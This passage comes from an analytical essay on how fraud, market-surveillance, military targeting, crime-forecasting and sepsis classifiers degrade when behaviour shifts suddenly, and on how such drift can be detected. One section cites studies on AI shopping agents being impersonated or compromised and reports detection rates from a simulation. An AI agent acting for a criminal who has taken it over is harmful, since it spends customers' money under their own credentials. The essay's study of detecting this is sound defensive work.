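FICO made the simplest repair by raising a threshold. It advised US clients to review and reject payments that scored above 900, instead of 850, on its scale of 1 to 999. Zoldi told Reuters that customer habits were changing too fast to rewrite the model. He said the higher threshold spared clients from reviewing 67% of the legitimate payments that scored above 850. He also said that in the first six months of the pandemic, clients detected 25% more of total US fraud than expected, and 60% more in the United Kingdom.

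These are the most specific figures that any of the firms gave, but they do not show whether FICO faced a shift in level or a loss of separation. Raising a threshold always reduces false alerts, so the 67% is weak evidence about the quality of the scores. The detection rate matters more, but Zoldi compares it with an expected rate without explaining how that rate was calculated. If clients did catch a larger share of fraud at a stricter threshold, either thieves' scores must have risen too, as in case A, or reviewers must have worked better with a shorter queue.

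Featurespace's engineers intervened only for garden equipment and power tools, which people at home were suddenly buying. These are mid-priced purchases that many customers had never made, so a fraud model might well flag them. American Express set manual overrides for certain types of transaction that its old model would have flagged as suspicious. Such overrides work quickly because they need no new data. They also let through thieves who buy the same things, so the losses depend on how soon thieves notice the overrides.

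American Express was also about to launch a new model in March 2020, built on data from before the lockdowns. The team decided to overhaul it, and the process took nearly a year instead of about three months. Team members say a single test could take up to a month because the lockdowns had moved everyone else online too, leaving their cloud provider short of capacity. The new model reached all 112 million cards in January 2021. The company describes no large problems after the launch, but gives no false positive rate for the old or new model.

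Santander also uses fraud models, but its account is the least specific. David Bailey, the bank's head of payments strategy, told FF News that Santander had always combined machine learning with other tools and "human intuition". He did not describe any feature that failed or any adjustment staff made.

FICO, Featurespace and American Express all say staff stepped in to correct for the lockdown, but Renshaw says Feedzai's systems remained stable and mentions no intervention. These accounts are weak evidence of how badly the models would have done without help, because a firm that lost control of its fraud queue would have had little reason to give an interview about it.

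### A measured fall at a French bank

In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection* (2023), Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues measured how a fraud model performs when nobody updates it, using online card payments from a major French bank. They trained LightGBM, a widely used supervised method based on decision trees, on three-quarters of the payments from 2018 and 2019 in each of two countries. They tested it on the remaining quarter and on payments from 2020 and 2021.

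| LightGBM | Country A, 2018–19 | Country A, 2020–21 | Country B, 2018–19 | Country B, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Average precision | 18.7% | 0.3% | 34.8% | 2.7% |

The AUC fell in both countries, which means the scores separated the two groups less well, and no single new threshold would have fixed that. If the scores in each group follow normal curves with equal spreads, the gap between the groups shrank from 1.8 standard deviations to 0.6 in country A, and from 2.1 to 1.0 in country B. Case B, the invented example in which only honest customers' scores rose, also ended with an AUC of 0.76.

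Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. For a random ranking, it equals the base rate. In country A, several other methods ranked payments about as well as chance, with an average precision of 0.15% to 0.17%. LightGBM's average precision fell from more than a hundred times that level to about twice it.

It is unclear how much of this the pandemic caused. Thimonier and colleagues merged two independent datasets, one for each period, so some of the difference may come from how the bank collected the data. Fraudsters also had two years to change their methods, and the researchers never updated the model, whereas American Express updates its own at least once a year. The test may also understate the damage, because the researchers removed cards with fewer than 50 payments, which excluded many people who had only just started to shop online.

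The study also tested eight anomaly detectors, and several of them lost much less than LightGBM. ECOD, for example, had an AUC of 0.62 in country A in both periods. These small losses are weak evidence against the expectation that a shock hurts anomaly detectors more, because the detectors already performed poorly. Even before the pandemic, the best of them reached only 0.69 in country A. That detector, which measures how far a payment lies from its nearest neighbours, fell from 0.66 to 0.49 in country B, slightly worse than chance. A bank would gain nothing by switching to a detector whose performance is stable but too low to be useful.

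### The Bank of England's survey

The widest evidence on banks comes from an August 2020 Bank of England survey, which Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew report in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (2020). The survey covered 26 banks, 17 British and nine foreign, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% of the sample (nine banks) said that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models.

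The question behind this figure covered machine learning in general, although people sometimes cite the figure as evidence that fraud detection failed. According to the Bank, banks had to recalibrate their models because unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders' permission to postpone payments) had moved so far. Those variables matter when predicting whether a borrower will repay but are of little use in judging whether a card payment is genuine, so the result concerns credit models at least as much as fraud models.

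The survey also recorded only whether an effect was small or large. Bholat and colleagues write that more research would be needed to judge how much the affected models mattered to the banks. The other 65% of banks may have had sound models, or they may not have checked. Banks took part voluntarily and reported their own assessments.

Smaller banks in particular told the Bank that the pandemic had increased their use of outside suppliers. If many banks use the same model, its mistakes will affect all of them at once, and a customer may have cards from two different banks declined. FICO's advice on thresholds also reached many banks together, which is beneficial when the advice is correct.

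### Market surveillance in March 2020

Stock exchanges, brokers and regulators use behavioural classifiers to find market abuse. The software typically looks for bursts of cancelled orders, which can indicate spoofing (placing orders without intending to complete them, to give a false impression of demand). It also looks for trades made shortly before a large price movement, which can indicate insider dealing (trading on information that is not yet public).

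Both features rely on calm markets. In a panic, honest traders constantly cancel and replace their orders because prices keep moving. Large price moves also become so common that almost any trade comes shortly before one. US markets pause trading in a share if its price stays too far from its recent average. FINRA's *Market Structure & COVID-19*, a podcast by the body that oversees US brokers, puts the normal number of such limit events between a few and nineteen a day. On 18 March 2020 there were 1,475.

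Tom Gira, who ran FINRA's market regulation, said that alerts from the software that tracks trading across several exchanges had risen by between 6% and 167%, depending on the pattern, and that volatility can create many false positives. He also said that share volume in March was about 120% above January's. If the figures cover the same weeks, alerts per share traded fell by more than half for the pattern with the smallest increase and rose by about a fifth for the pattern with the largest.

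Trading firms' own systems reacted far more strongly than FINRA's. The consultancy Greenwich Associates (2020) reports that alerts at many firms rose by more than 600% from January. Global Trading's *The Challenges of Surveillance Technology* gives regional figures from the same research, including a rise of 874% for a sample of firms in the Americas, which is almost ten times as many alerts on little more than twice the volume. The data come from Nasdaq, which sells surveillance software, and include no false positive rate. One likely reason for the difference is that many firms' rules react to any large price movement, while FINRA's patterns detect particular sequences of orders.

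Investigators' conclusions might show how useful these alerts were, but the British figures are hard to interpret. Firms send a report to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK market regulator, when they still find the trading suspicious after investigating an alert. According to Bloomberg's *Suspicious U.K. Trading Alerts Plunge as Dealers Work From Home*, the FCA received 215 such reports in April 2020, the fewest since the rules took effect in 2016, compared with more than 600 in some earlier months. Over the same weeks, compliance consultants described a spike in automated alerts.

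False alarms may have buried the real cases, which would explain why alerts rose while reports fell. But staff were also ill, calls were going unrecorded, and a trader alone at home may be less likely to report a colleague. The FCA suggested that firms might have been taking stronger steps against financial crime. The counts alone can't rule out any of these explanations. *Heightened risk of market abuse in a remote working context*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, mentions a practical way to find out, which is to review afterwards the risks that the volume of alerts may have masked.

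The US share volume that marked a panic in March 2020 had become ordinary by March 2026. Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2025) puts the March 2020 average at 15.65 billion shares a day, a record that stood until March 2025. Virtu's *US Market Structure Monthly* (2026) puts the March 2026 average at 20.5 billion, only 3% above February's. A surveillance alert set at the 2020 level would by then have gone off on most days.

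### Bank runs

In a bank run, more and more customers move their money out. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in a single day. Someone who takes over an account also tends to empty it quickly, often to a recipient the customer has never paid before.

Suppose that in a normal week 20% of hijacked accounts and 0.02% of ordinary ones send most of their balance to a new recipient, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. At a bank with a million accounts, 1,000 of them hijacked, flagging this behaviour would catch about 200 hijacked accounts and 200 ordinary ones, so half the flags would be correct. If a bank run leads 10% of ordinary customers to do the same, the ratio falls to 2, and the bank would flag about 100,000 ordinary accounts along with the 200 hijacked ones.

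During a run, banks that receive the money may mistake legitimate new accounts for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect and pass on stolen money. A new account that takes in a large sum on its first day can look like a mule account, but it may belong to a small firm trying to protect its payroll. Device and location still help detect account hijacking, since a frightened customer can transfer money from their usual phone and location.

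Features that identify the customer or device do not help against a fraudster who phones customers, pretends to be their bank and persuades them to move their savings to a "safe" account. The customer makes the transfer personally, from a known device, so only the amount and the new recipient look suspicious. During a bank run, many legitimate transfers share both features, and the caller's story becomes more believable.

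### Customers who send software to shop

AI shopping agents, programs that browse and pay on a customer's behalf, could weaken many of the same features even when there is no emergency. An agent can shop at four in the morning, from a data centre in another country, and compare twenty unfamiliar shops in a minute. A classifier built for human customers can mistake this for the automated attacks criminals use to test stolen cards.

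Shops can probably still tell agents from people. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with human users and found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement reliably distinguished the agents from the humans. Technical details of the browser worked less well, especially when several agents used the same browser. But detecting agents helps identify fraud only while few honest customers use them. If half of fraudulent orders and 0.1% of honest ones are automated, automation has a likelihood ratio of 500 for fraud. If the share of honest orders placed through agents rises to 10%, the ratio falls to 5, even if the shop identifies every agent correctly.

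The remaining task is to tell an honest customer's agent from one that a criminal controls. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) tested this in a simulation. Its detection system caught 99.73% of attempts to impersonate an agent, but only 72.27% of attacks through a genuine agent that someone had compromised. A compromised agent is harder to spot because it still has the customer's real account and permissions. According to the paper, the results are not evidence of how the system would perform in live commerce.

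Fraud can also come from the seller. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests agents that spend money against twenty types of fraud. In six of them the seller is who it claims to be, and in some of these it delivers the service but charges too much. Identity checks cannot detect this, so a classifier would have to know what a fair price is. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, a company in this field, and built the test using totals from real payments. The median payment in their data was $0.007, and one human review cost 143 times as much, or about a dollar. At that price, a firm can afford to have people check a small sample of payments but not every flagged one.

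Adoption of agents may look like slow drift as a few more customers start using them each month, but behaviour can still change abruptly because thousands of customers may rely on the same program. If its developer releases an update that makes it compare more shops or pay in smaller instalments, all those customers will depart from their personal baselines on the same night, without a war or pandemic to alert the bank.

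## Which features fail in war and policing

Armies and police forces also run behavioural classifiers. A war or a lockdown can change both what people do and how much of it reaches the database. Banks largely escaped the second problem in 2020 because they still had a record of every payment when customers changed their habits.

The main wartime example is Lavender, a tool the Israeli military reportedly used to score almost everyone in Gaza for suspected membership of an armed group. Its features may have included repeated changes of phone and address, which became part of ordinary life in Gaza once the war began.

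### Learning from a list of known members

The fraud models described so far learn from payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, or use no labels. An intelligence service has a list of people it believes to be members of an armed group, but no labels for anyone else. Most unlisted people are civilians, but some are members the service hasn't identified. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a model to distinguish listed people from everyone else, then uses it to find the unlisted people who most resemble those on the list.

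Let *y* be 1 for a member and *s* be 1 for someone on the list. If the list contains only members, the chance that a person with features *x* is on it is

p(s=1|x) = p(s=1|y=1, x) × p(y=1|x)

If every member is equally likely to be on the list, the first factor is a constant, *c*. Ranking people by their probability of being on the list then also ranks them by their probability of membership, and dividing the first probability by *c* gives the second. For example, if the service knows a fifth of all members, and 10% of people with a certain record are on the list, then half the people with that record are members.

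Both conditions look doubtful in Gaza. *‘Lavender’*, Abraham's (2024) investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, cites an officer who said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. The known members were probably not a random sample, so the model may have learned what made people known to Israeli intelligence. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained the system, said the training data included civil defence workers and staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on such a list will partly select people who communicate like rescue workers.

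If the listed members' records date from before a war and everyone else's from during it, the model can learn to distinguish peacetime records from wartime ones instead of members from civilians.

### What is documented and what is reported

The strongest evidence about the method comes from the military's own officers. Human Rights Watch describes a February 2023 presentation by an officer who led the data science work of Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the military. He presented a tool "for finding new terrorists" that used positive-unlabelled learning. He said it dated from 2021 in Gaza. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. According to Abraham, who obtained footage and slides, the officer also said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold".

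Most public knowledge of Lavender's use in the war comes from six anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham. They said it rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 and, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, they said, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists for suspected junior militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the person was male.

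Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, describe the scoring similarly. They say it combined phone locations, video surveillance, payments, family relationships and other data, and that anyone above a chosen score became a target. They are outside researchers and cite journalists' investigations for the data sources, so their account is not independent confirmation.

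The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this description. It told The Guardian that the tool is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one, and says its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

This denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, which describes software that rates people by their similarity to known militants. Both could be accurate if the presentation was about a different tool, or if the military does not regard a ranking for analysts as a prediction. The statement about directives doesn't rule out the officers' account, because a rule requiring independent checks doesn't show that staff made them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis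 from a British defence think tank, points out that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

### Phones and addresses during displacement

The possible link with displacement comes from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, about a "target machine" much like Lavender. According to Human Rights Watch, the book's grounds for suspicion include membership of a chat group with a suspected militant and "merely changing phones or addresses repeatedly". These are examples from a book, and Lavender's features are not public. Sariel also expected the machine to find features on its own over time, so even a complete list of the features its designers chose might not match those the model used.

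Suppose that before the war 20% of members and 2% of civilians moved often, a likelihood ratio of 10. The war then displaced about 90% of Gaza's population, many people more than once. If a database counted anyone who had left their registered address as moving often, about 90% of civilians would have the feature. Its ratio could then be at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, even if every member had moved. A stricter feature might keep more signal. If 30% of civilians had moved at least four times, the ratio for that feature could be as high as 3.3.

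The behaviour changed very quickly. On 13 October 2023, six days after the Hamas-led attack on Israel, the military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. Many of their registered addresses later stopped referring to usable buildings. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites UN satellite analysis which found that about 78% of Gaza's structures had been damaged or destroyed by July 2025.

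One intelligence source told Abraham that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war, losing them or giving them to friends or wives. Sources also said that Lavender sometimes flagged people using a device that had once belonged to a Hamas operative. As more phones change hands, more civilians will have one that an operative once used. This is worse than a feature losing its signal, because the classifier attributes one person's past to someone else.

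Displacement can also distort a feature based on sharing a chat group with a known militant, because larger groups are more likely to contain one. If 1% of the people who might join a group are known militants and people join independently, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 200 has an 87% chance. Displaced people who join large groups to find water or missing relatives could therefore acquire this feature without meeting anyone new. In practice, militants probably cluster in certain groups, which would lower both percentages.

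The power cuts and the damage to the phone network affected the records themselves. Phone masts give only a rough location for a phone, and Human Rights Watch notes that the damage would have made it less accurate. If the nearest mast is destroyed, a phone may connect to a more distant one and seem to have moved while its owner stayed in the same room. A dead battery can also make a person disappear from the data for days.

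This matters for finding people as well as scoring them. The officers described another tool, "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the military when a marked person entered the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function. In the documentary *NAZA*, officers said that the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone were enough to trigger an airstrike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*. The military did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the film. The film's directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in *'NAZA'* that in many cases the target was not in the house. Borrowed phones may explain some of these cases, but according to the earlier investigation, the cause was officers' failure to check the information in real time.

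By mid-October 2023 the military was monitoring the evacuation by tracking more than a million phones on a live map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks. Anyone who compared this map with the scores could have seen that changes of address no longer meant what they had in September. No public evidence shows whether anyone made this comparison. Some of the military's reference data seem to have been much older. Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from the monitoring system in the source code of the military's evacuation website, and the population figures matched a ten-year-old census.

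### Whether displacement raised the scores

Displacement may have led Lavender to rate civilians as more like militants, but this is an inference. It assumes that Lavender used changes of address and phone as features, that the database recorded these changes during the war, and that the model kept its pre-war weights. If engineers retrained it on wartime data for both groups, it would probably have learned to ignore changes of address. It might also have learned to treat staying put as suspicious, although people also stay because they are too ill to travel or have nowhere safe to go.

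A modest rise in the ratings would have been enough to do great harm. The 37,000 marked people were 1.6% of the population. If the ratings followed a normal curve and displacement raised each one by half a standard deviation, the same threshold would have marked 5%, or about 116,000 people. This calculation is only illustrative, because no public data show how the ratings were distributed or how that distribution changed.

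The reported number of marked people can't show such a rise. Like the length of a bank's alert queue, it depends on the threshold as much as on the scores, and officers moved the threshold to suit demand. One officer told Abraham that on days when they ran out of targets they "attacked at a lower threshold", and that this brought in police and civil defence workers.

The only reported test came before the army approved automatic use of the lists. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people that Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. This figure measures precision, because the sample included only people the system had marked. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, and roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people marked would have been marked wrongly.

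Even that range is probably too favourable. The test took place about a week after the evacuation order, when features that build up over months would barely have reflected the displacement. The range also applies to the threshold in use at the time. If 20,000 people scored above that threshold and 90% were members, and lowering it added 17,000 people of whom 60% were members, overall precision would fall to 76%. It is also unclear what evidence the staff used to confirm affiliation. If they used the same phone and contact data that had produced the rating, the test mainly showed that their judgements matched the software's output.

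Checking that a person was male could do little to correct these errors. If the armed wings have no women, as the army assumed, being male only about doubles the odds that a person is a militant, because roughly half of civilians are also male. Men and women both fled, so the check could not distinguish a militant from a man whose rating had risen because he had lost his home.

### How crime forecasts learn from police records

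Place-based crime forecasting scores locations instead of people. The software divides a city into small cells, estimates how much crime each will have during the next shift, and lists the highest-scoring cells for extra patrols. Police call high-crime places "hot spots".

One common type of model assumes that crime attracts more crime, for example because burglars return to a street they know. It estimates the expected rate of crime in a cell at time *t* as

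λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e<sup>−ω(t − t<sub>i</sub>)</sup>

where μ is the cell's long-term background rate and t<sub>i</sub> are the times of its past crimes. Each crime leads on average to θ further ones, and its influence fades at a rate ω. If θ is below 1, the average rate is μ/(1 − θ). With a background rate of 0.2 burglaries a week and a θ of 0.5, a cell would have 0.4 burglaries a week.

The two parts respond to a shock at different speeds. The influence of recent crimes fades within weeks, so the forecast drops soon after burglaries stop. The background rate changes much more slowly. If the software estimates it from the past year, then after a month of lockdown, eleven of the twelve months of data predate the lockdown.

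The model's only data on crime are police records. Recorded burglaries depend on residents noticing and reporting them, while recorded drug offences depend largely on where officers search. A model trained on drug arrests may therefore direct officers back to places they have already searched. In a lockdown, the public and the police both change their behaviour, and the records combine the effects of both changes.

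### Los Angeles and Indianapolis in 2020

In *Impact of social distancing during COVID-19 pandemic on crime in Los Angeles* (2020), Mohler, Bertozzi and colleagues expected lockdowns to change crime substantially because, they argued, a crime requires an offender to meet a suitable target where nobody is present to prevent it. Burglars, for instance, rely on homes being empty during the day. Stay-at-home orders keep people in those homes and take many possible robbery victims off the street, but they also confine victims of domestic violence with their abusers.

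The researchers compared daily calls to the police before 16 March 2020, when schools and bars closed, with calls after each city's stay-at-home order. Their regression adjusted for the day of the week and the week of the month. The starting levels in this table are for the regression's reference day, so they are not simple averages. An asterisk marks a change that was still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many categories.

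| Calls or stops per day | Los Angeles, before | Change | Indianapolis, before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 102 | −19* | 20 | −2 |
| Robbery | 38 | −5* | 6 | −2 |
| Assault and battery | 189 | −3 | 10 | 0 |
| Vehicle theft | 29 | +4 | 19 | 0 |
| Domestic violence | 115 | +13* | 87 | +14* |
| Vandalism | 51 | −3 | 23 | +3 |
| Traffic stops | 326 | −191* | 253 | −231* |

Apart from traffic stops, the changes were small for such an upheaval. Mohler and colleagues conclude that people still found about as many opportunities for crime as before. In Los Angeles, total calls across the six types fell by only about 2%, because the rise in domestic violence offset much of the fall in burglary. A police analyst who watched only the total would have seen almost no sign that the mix of calls had changed.

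These figures are best treated as rough. They cover only two cities and about a month of lockdown. The regression uses no earlier years, so it counts any normal difference between winter and April as an effect of the orders. Phone location data also show that people started staying at home 8 to 10 days before the orders, so the Los Angeles baseline includes several days of changed behaviour, which makes the estimated effect slightly too small. Two of the researchers, Mohler and Brantingham, sat on the board of PredPol, a company that sold crime-forecasting software. A finding of stable crime suits such a company, but the paper discloses the connection and anyone can examine the regression results.

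The measured change in crime also depends on the data source. In Los Angeles, calls about burglary fell by about 19%, but burglaries in verified crime reports fell by about 12%, which was not significant after the correction. For robbery, calls fell by 13% and verified reports by 26%. Two forecasting systems in the same city could have received quite different figures for the same month, depending on which records they used.

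### Whether hot spots moved or shrank

If crime falls by the same proportion in every cell, a forecast's scores will be too high but will still rank the cells correctly. If crime instead moves to different cells, patrols go to the wrong ones. In this invented example, a city has three cells and enough officers to patrol one.

| Crimes per week | Before | Every cell halves | Crime moves |
|---|---|---|---|
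| Street of bars | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Shopping street | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Housing estate | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 12 | 12 |

Under the old forecast, the patrol goes to the street of bars, where 42% of the crime takes place. If crime halves everywhere, the street's share stays at 42%. If crime shifts toward the housing estate, the street's share falls to 17% and the estate's is 58%. The city has 12 crimes in both cases, so the citywide count doesn't show which has happened.

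Mohler and colleagues counted crime for whole cities and did not test any forecasts, so their results don't show whether hot spots moved. The changing mix of crime suggests some movement, because more domestic violence calls and fewer robbery calls would shift the total towards homes and away from the street. This could affect a system that forecasts all crime together, even if each type of crime kept its own hot spots, but not one that forecasts only robbery. Burglary is harder to predict. A lockdown fills homes and empties shops and offices, so burglars might switch from homes to businesses without changing the number of burglaries much.

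A police force could check whether its hot spots moved or shrank in place by calculating what share of April's crimes fell in the cells that its early March forecast ranked highest. If that share stayed about the same as in February, the hot spots had mostly shrunk in place. A sharp drop would suggest that they had moved, unless residents or officers in some parts of the city had changed how they reported crime.

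### Changes in behaviour and changes in recording

That proviso applies to people as well as places. If the police or an army record only some of the behaviour they look for, the likelihood ratio they measure is

measured ratio = true ratio × (share recorded in the target group) / (share recorded among ordinary cases)

When a power cut hides half of all phone changes among both militants and civilians, the measured ratio of the two groups' rates stays the same, although there is less data to estimate it from. But suppose militants are four times as likely as civilians to change phones, and the service records 80% of civilians' changes and only 20% of militants'. The measured ratio is then 1, and the feature looks worthless even though the behaviour still differs.

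| Case | Did behaviour change? | Did recording change? |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments in 2020 | Yes, a great deal | Hardly |
| Phones and addresses in Gaza | Yes, for most of the population | Yes, through power cuts, damaged masts and shared phones |
| Burglary calls in Los Angeles | Probably, as more people were at home | Possibly, as calls fell more than verified reports |
| Domestic violence calls in both cities | Probably | Possibly, in either direction |
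| Traffic stops in both cities | Yes, fewer people drove | Yes, officers stopped fewer of them |

Domestic violence figures can depend heavily on how much of the violence is reported. Calls in Los Angeles rose by about 11.5%, and according to Mohler and colleagues, about half of such violence normally goes unreported. If reporting had risen from 50% to 56%, perhaps because neighbours were at home to hear the violence, that alone would explain the rise in calls. If reporting had instead fallen to 40% because victims could not phone with the abuser in the room, violence would have risen by about 39%.

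A second record of the same events can narrow this range. Reported aggravated assaults in Los Angeles, which include some domestic violence, did not rise. In *Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Domestic Violence in Los Angeles*, Miller, Segal and Spencer (2020) compare emergency calls, recorded crimes, arrests and calls to a domestic violence hotline because earlier research had found inconsistent effects across measures and cities. Hotline calls are especially useful because they do not depend on a victim's willingness to involve the police.

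Traffic stops are the clearest case of a change in recording, because a stop is something the police do. They fell by about 58% in Los Angeles and 91% in Indianapolis, where the department had told officers to use discretion and avoid unnecessary contact. Offences that officers discover during stops, such as carrying drugs or illegal guns, would have largely disappeared from the records even if just as many drivers were committing them. A forecasting model trained on those offences would have rated the affected streets as safer in April, then shown an apparent crime wave when officers started stopping cars again.

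## Detecting that the whole population has changed

After a war, a flood or a smaller shock such as a two-day power cut in one town, a bank can use its own records to measure how many of its customers have changed their behaviour, and in what way. It can do this without knowing who is a fraudster. News reports don't provide these measurements, and they may not cover the smaller shocks at all.

The simplest monitor counts alerts per active case. An operator would probably then track the share of people outside their own usual range, next measure drift in each feature, and finally test all the features together.

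### Alerts per active case

Active cases are the accounts that made a payment that day, or the patients who were in hospital. Dividing the day's alerts by the number of active cases matters because a crisis often changes that number too.

The clearest example comes from the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to score patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts can be monitored in the same way as a behavioural classifier's, although it scores illness. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted at most one alert per patient per day, at a threshold of 6, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first Covid-19 case.

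| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the 21-day row, daily alerts rose by 43% while patient numbers fell by 35%. In the week starting 7 days after the first case, the raw alert count was still slightly below its average for the previous nine weeks, but alerts per patient had already reached 10.6%, up from between 8.5% and 9.6% in those nine weeks. Dividing by the number of patients would have given about a week's extra warning.

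The rise shows that something changed, but not that the alerts were false. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek reports two possible explanations from one of the researchers. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more likely to trigger an alert. The model may also have become less accurate because Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients.

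Cancelled operations can't explain the whole increase in alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining patients would have produced only 953 alerts a day, equal to 14% of their number. The other 410 of the 1,363 daily alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than before or whom the model misjudged. If 10% of alerts were correct before the pandemic and the extra alerts were equally accurate, about 136 a day were now correct. If the extra alerts were all false, about 95 a day were correct and precision had fallen to 7%. The hospitals would have counted the same number of alerts in both cases, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

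Even correct alerts can be a burden. The University of Michigan paused the system in April 2020 after nurses said they were getting too many alerts. Wong and colleagues also point out that many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection, so they may not suit patients with Covid-19.

### People outside their own usual range

Alert counts depend on the classifier and its threshold, so a bank that raises the threshold can hide the change it is trying to measure. The bank can measure the change more directly without the classifier. It sets a limit for each account, such as a level of daily spending that the account exceeds on only 1% of days, and counts how many accounts exceed their limits each day. This measures synchrony, the extent to which people break their habits at the same time.

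Suppose a bank has a million accounts and they behave independently. On a normal day 1% of them exceed their limits, and the standard deviation of this share is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0001

or 0.01 percentage points. A rise to 1.5% is 50 standard deviations above normal, which chance can't plausibly explain.

The same weather, paydays and football matches affect many real customers at once. As with false flags, even a slight correlation ρ between each pair of accounts makes the total vary much more. If ρ is 0.001, the standard deviation becomes about 0.31 percentage points. A day at 1.5% is then only 1.6 standard deviations above normal, and the bank could expect one roughly every 18 days. Having more customers hardly helps, because with so many accounts the standard deviation is already close to √(0.01 × 0.99 × ρ), which doesn't depend on the number of accounts.

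The bank therefore has to set its margin from the variation between past days instead of the formula for independent accounts. If the share on ordinary Tuesdays has had a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, a margin of four standard deviations is 0.2 points, and a share of 1.5% on a Tuesday would still clearly trigger the alarm.

A test for population change also has to compare each day with similar days. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* examines in-person card payments in Belgium over 92 days in 2015. For every pair of days, the researchers trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day and tested how well it identified which day other payments came from. The days fell into four groups: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays. A bank could set a separate normal range for each group, and another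 for paydays.

Holidays and paydays are useful for calibrating the monitor because they are harmless and the bank knows their dates in advance. If the monitor doesn't react on Christmas Eve, it is probably broken. If 3% of accounts exceed their limits every Christmas Eve, the bank can check how well its fraud scores worked on those days and use the results as a reference for a crisis of similar size. This works for spending but less well for devices or locations. A payday doesn't make people change phones, so the bank may have no past data on how well its scores work when 3% of accounts are on new devices.

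Each account needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. If a curfew leads half of a bank's customers to stock up and the other half to stop spending, average spending may not change, even though almost everyone is spending outside their usual range.

### Drift in each feature

The next step is to find out which features have changed. Lenders commonly use the population stability index, or PSI. To calculate it, the bank sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin at baseline, *e<sub>i</sub>*, with the share now, *a<sub>i</sub>*:

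PSI = Σ (a<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>i</sub>) × ln(a<sub>i</sub> / e<sub>i</sub>)

The index is 0 when nothing has changed. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) gives 0.2 as the standard alarm level in industry.

An alarm level of 0.2 for the PSI is poorly suited to rare features, which are often the most useful for finding fraud. In the earlier example, an evacuation raises the share of ordinary accounts with a new device from 0.5% to 5%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2. The PSI is 0.11, too low to trigger an alarm. It reaches 0.2 when about 7.6% of accounts have a new device, by which time the ratio is 1.3 and the feature is almost worthless. For rare features, the bank would do better to monitor the frequency directly.

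The same alarm level of 0.2 is too lenient for the classifier's scores. If the scores follow a normal curve and all rise by *d* standard deviations, the PSI with many narrow bins is about *d*², so the alarm goes off only once scores have risen by about 0.45 standard deviations. For the bank with a million accounts and a threshold of 2.5, a rise of that size would increase false alerts from 6,200 to about 20,000.

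Small samples can make the population stability index (PSI) give false alarms. With ten bins and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/*n* for *n* new cases, or 0.18 for 50 cases. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing had changed. With 50 cases a day, the PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days. With 100 cases it did so on 29 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. A large bank would have enough cases overall to avoid this problem, but would be at risk if it calculated the PSI separately for each village.

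A two-sample test takes account of sample size. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max |F<sub>old</sub>(x) − F<sub>new</sub>(x)|

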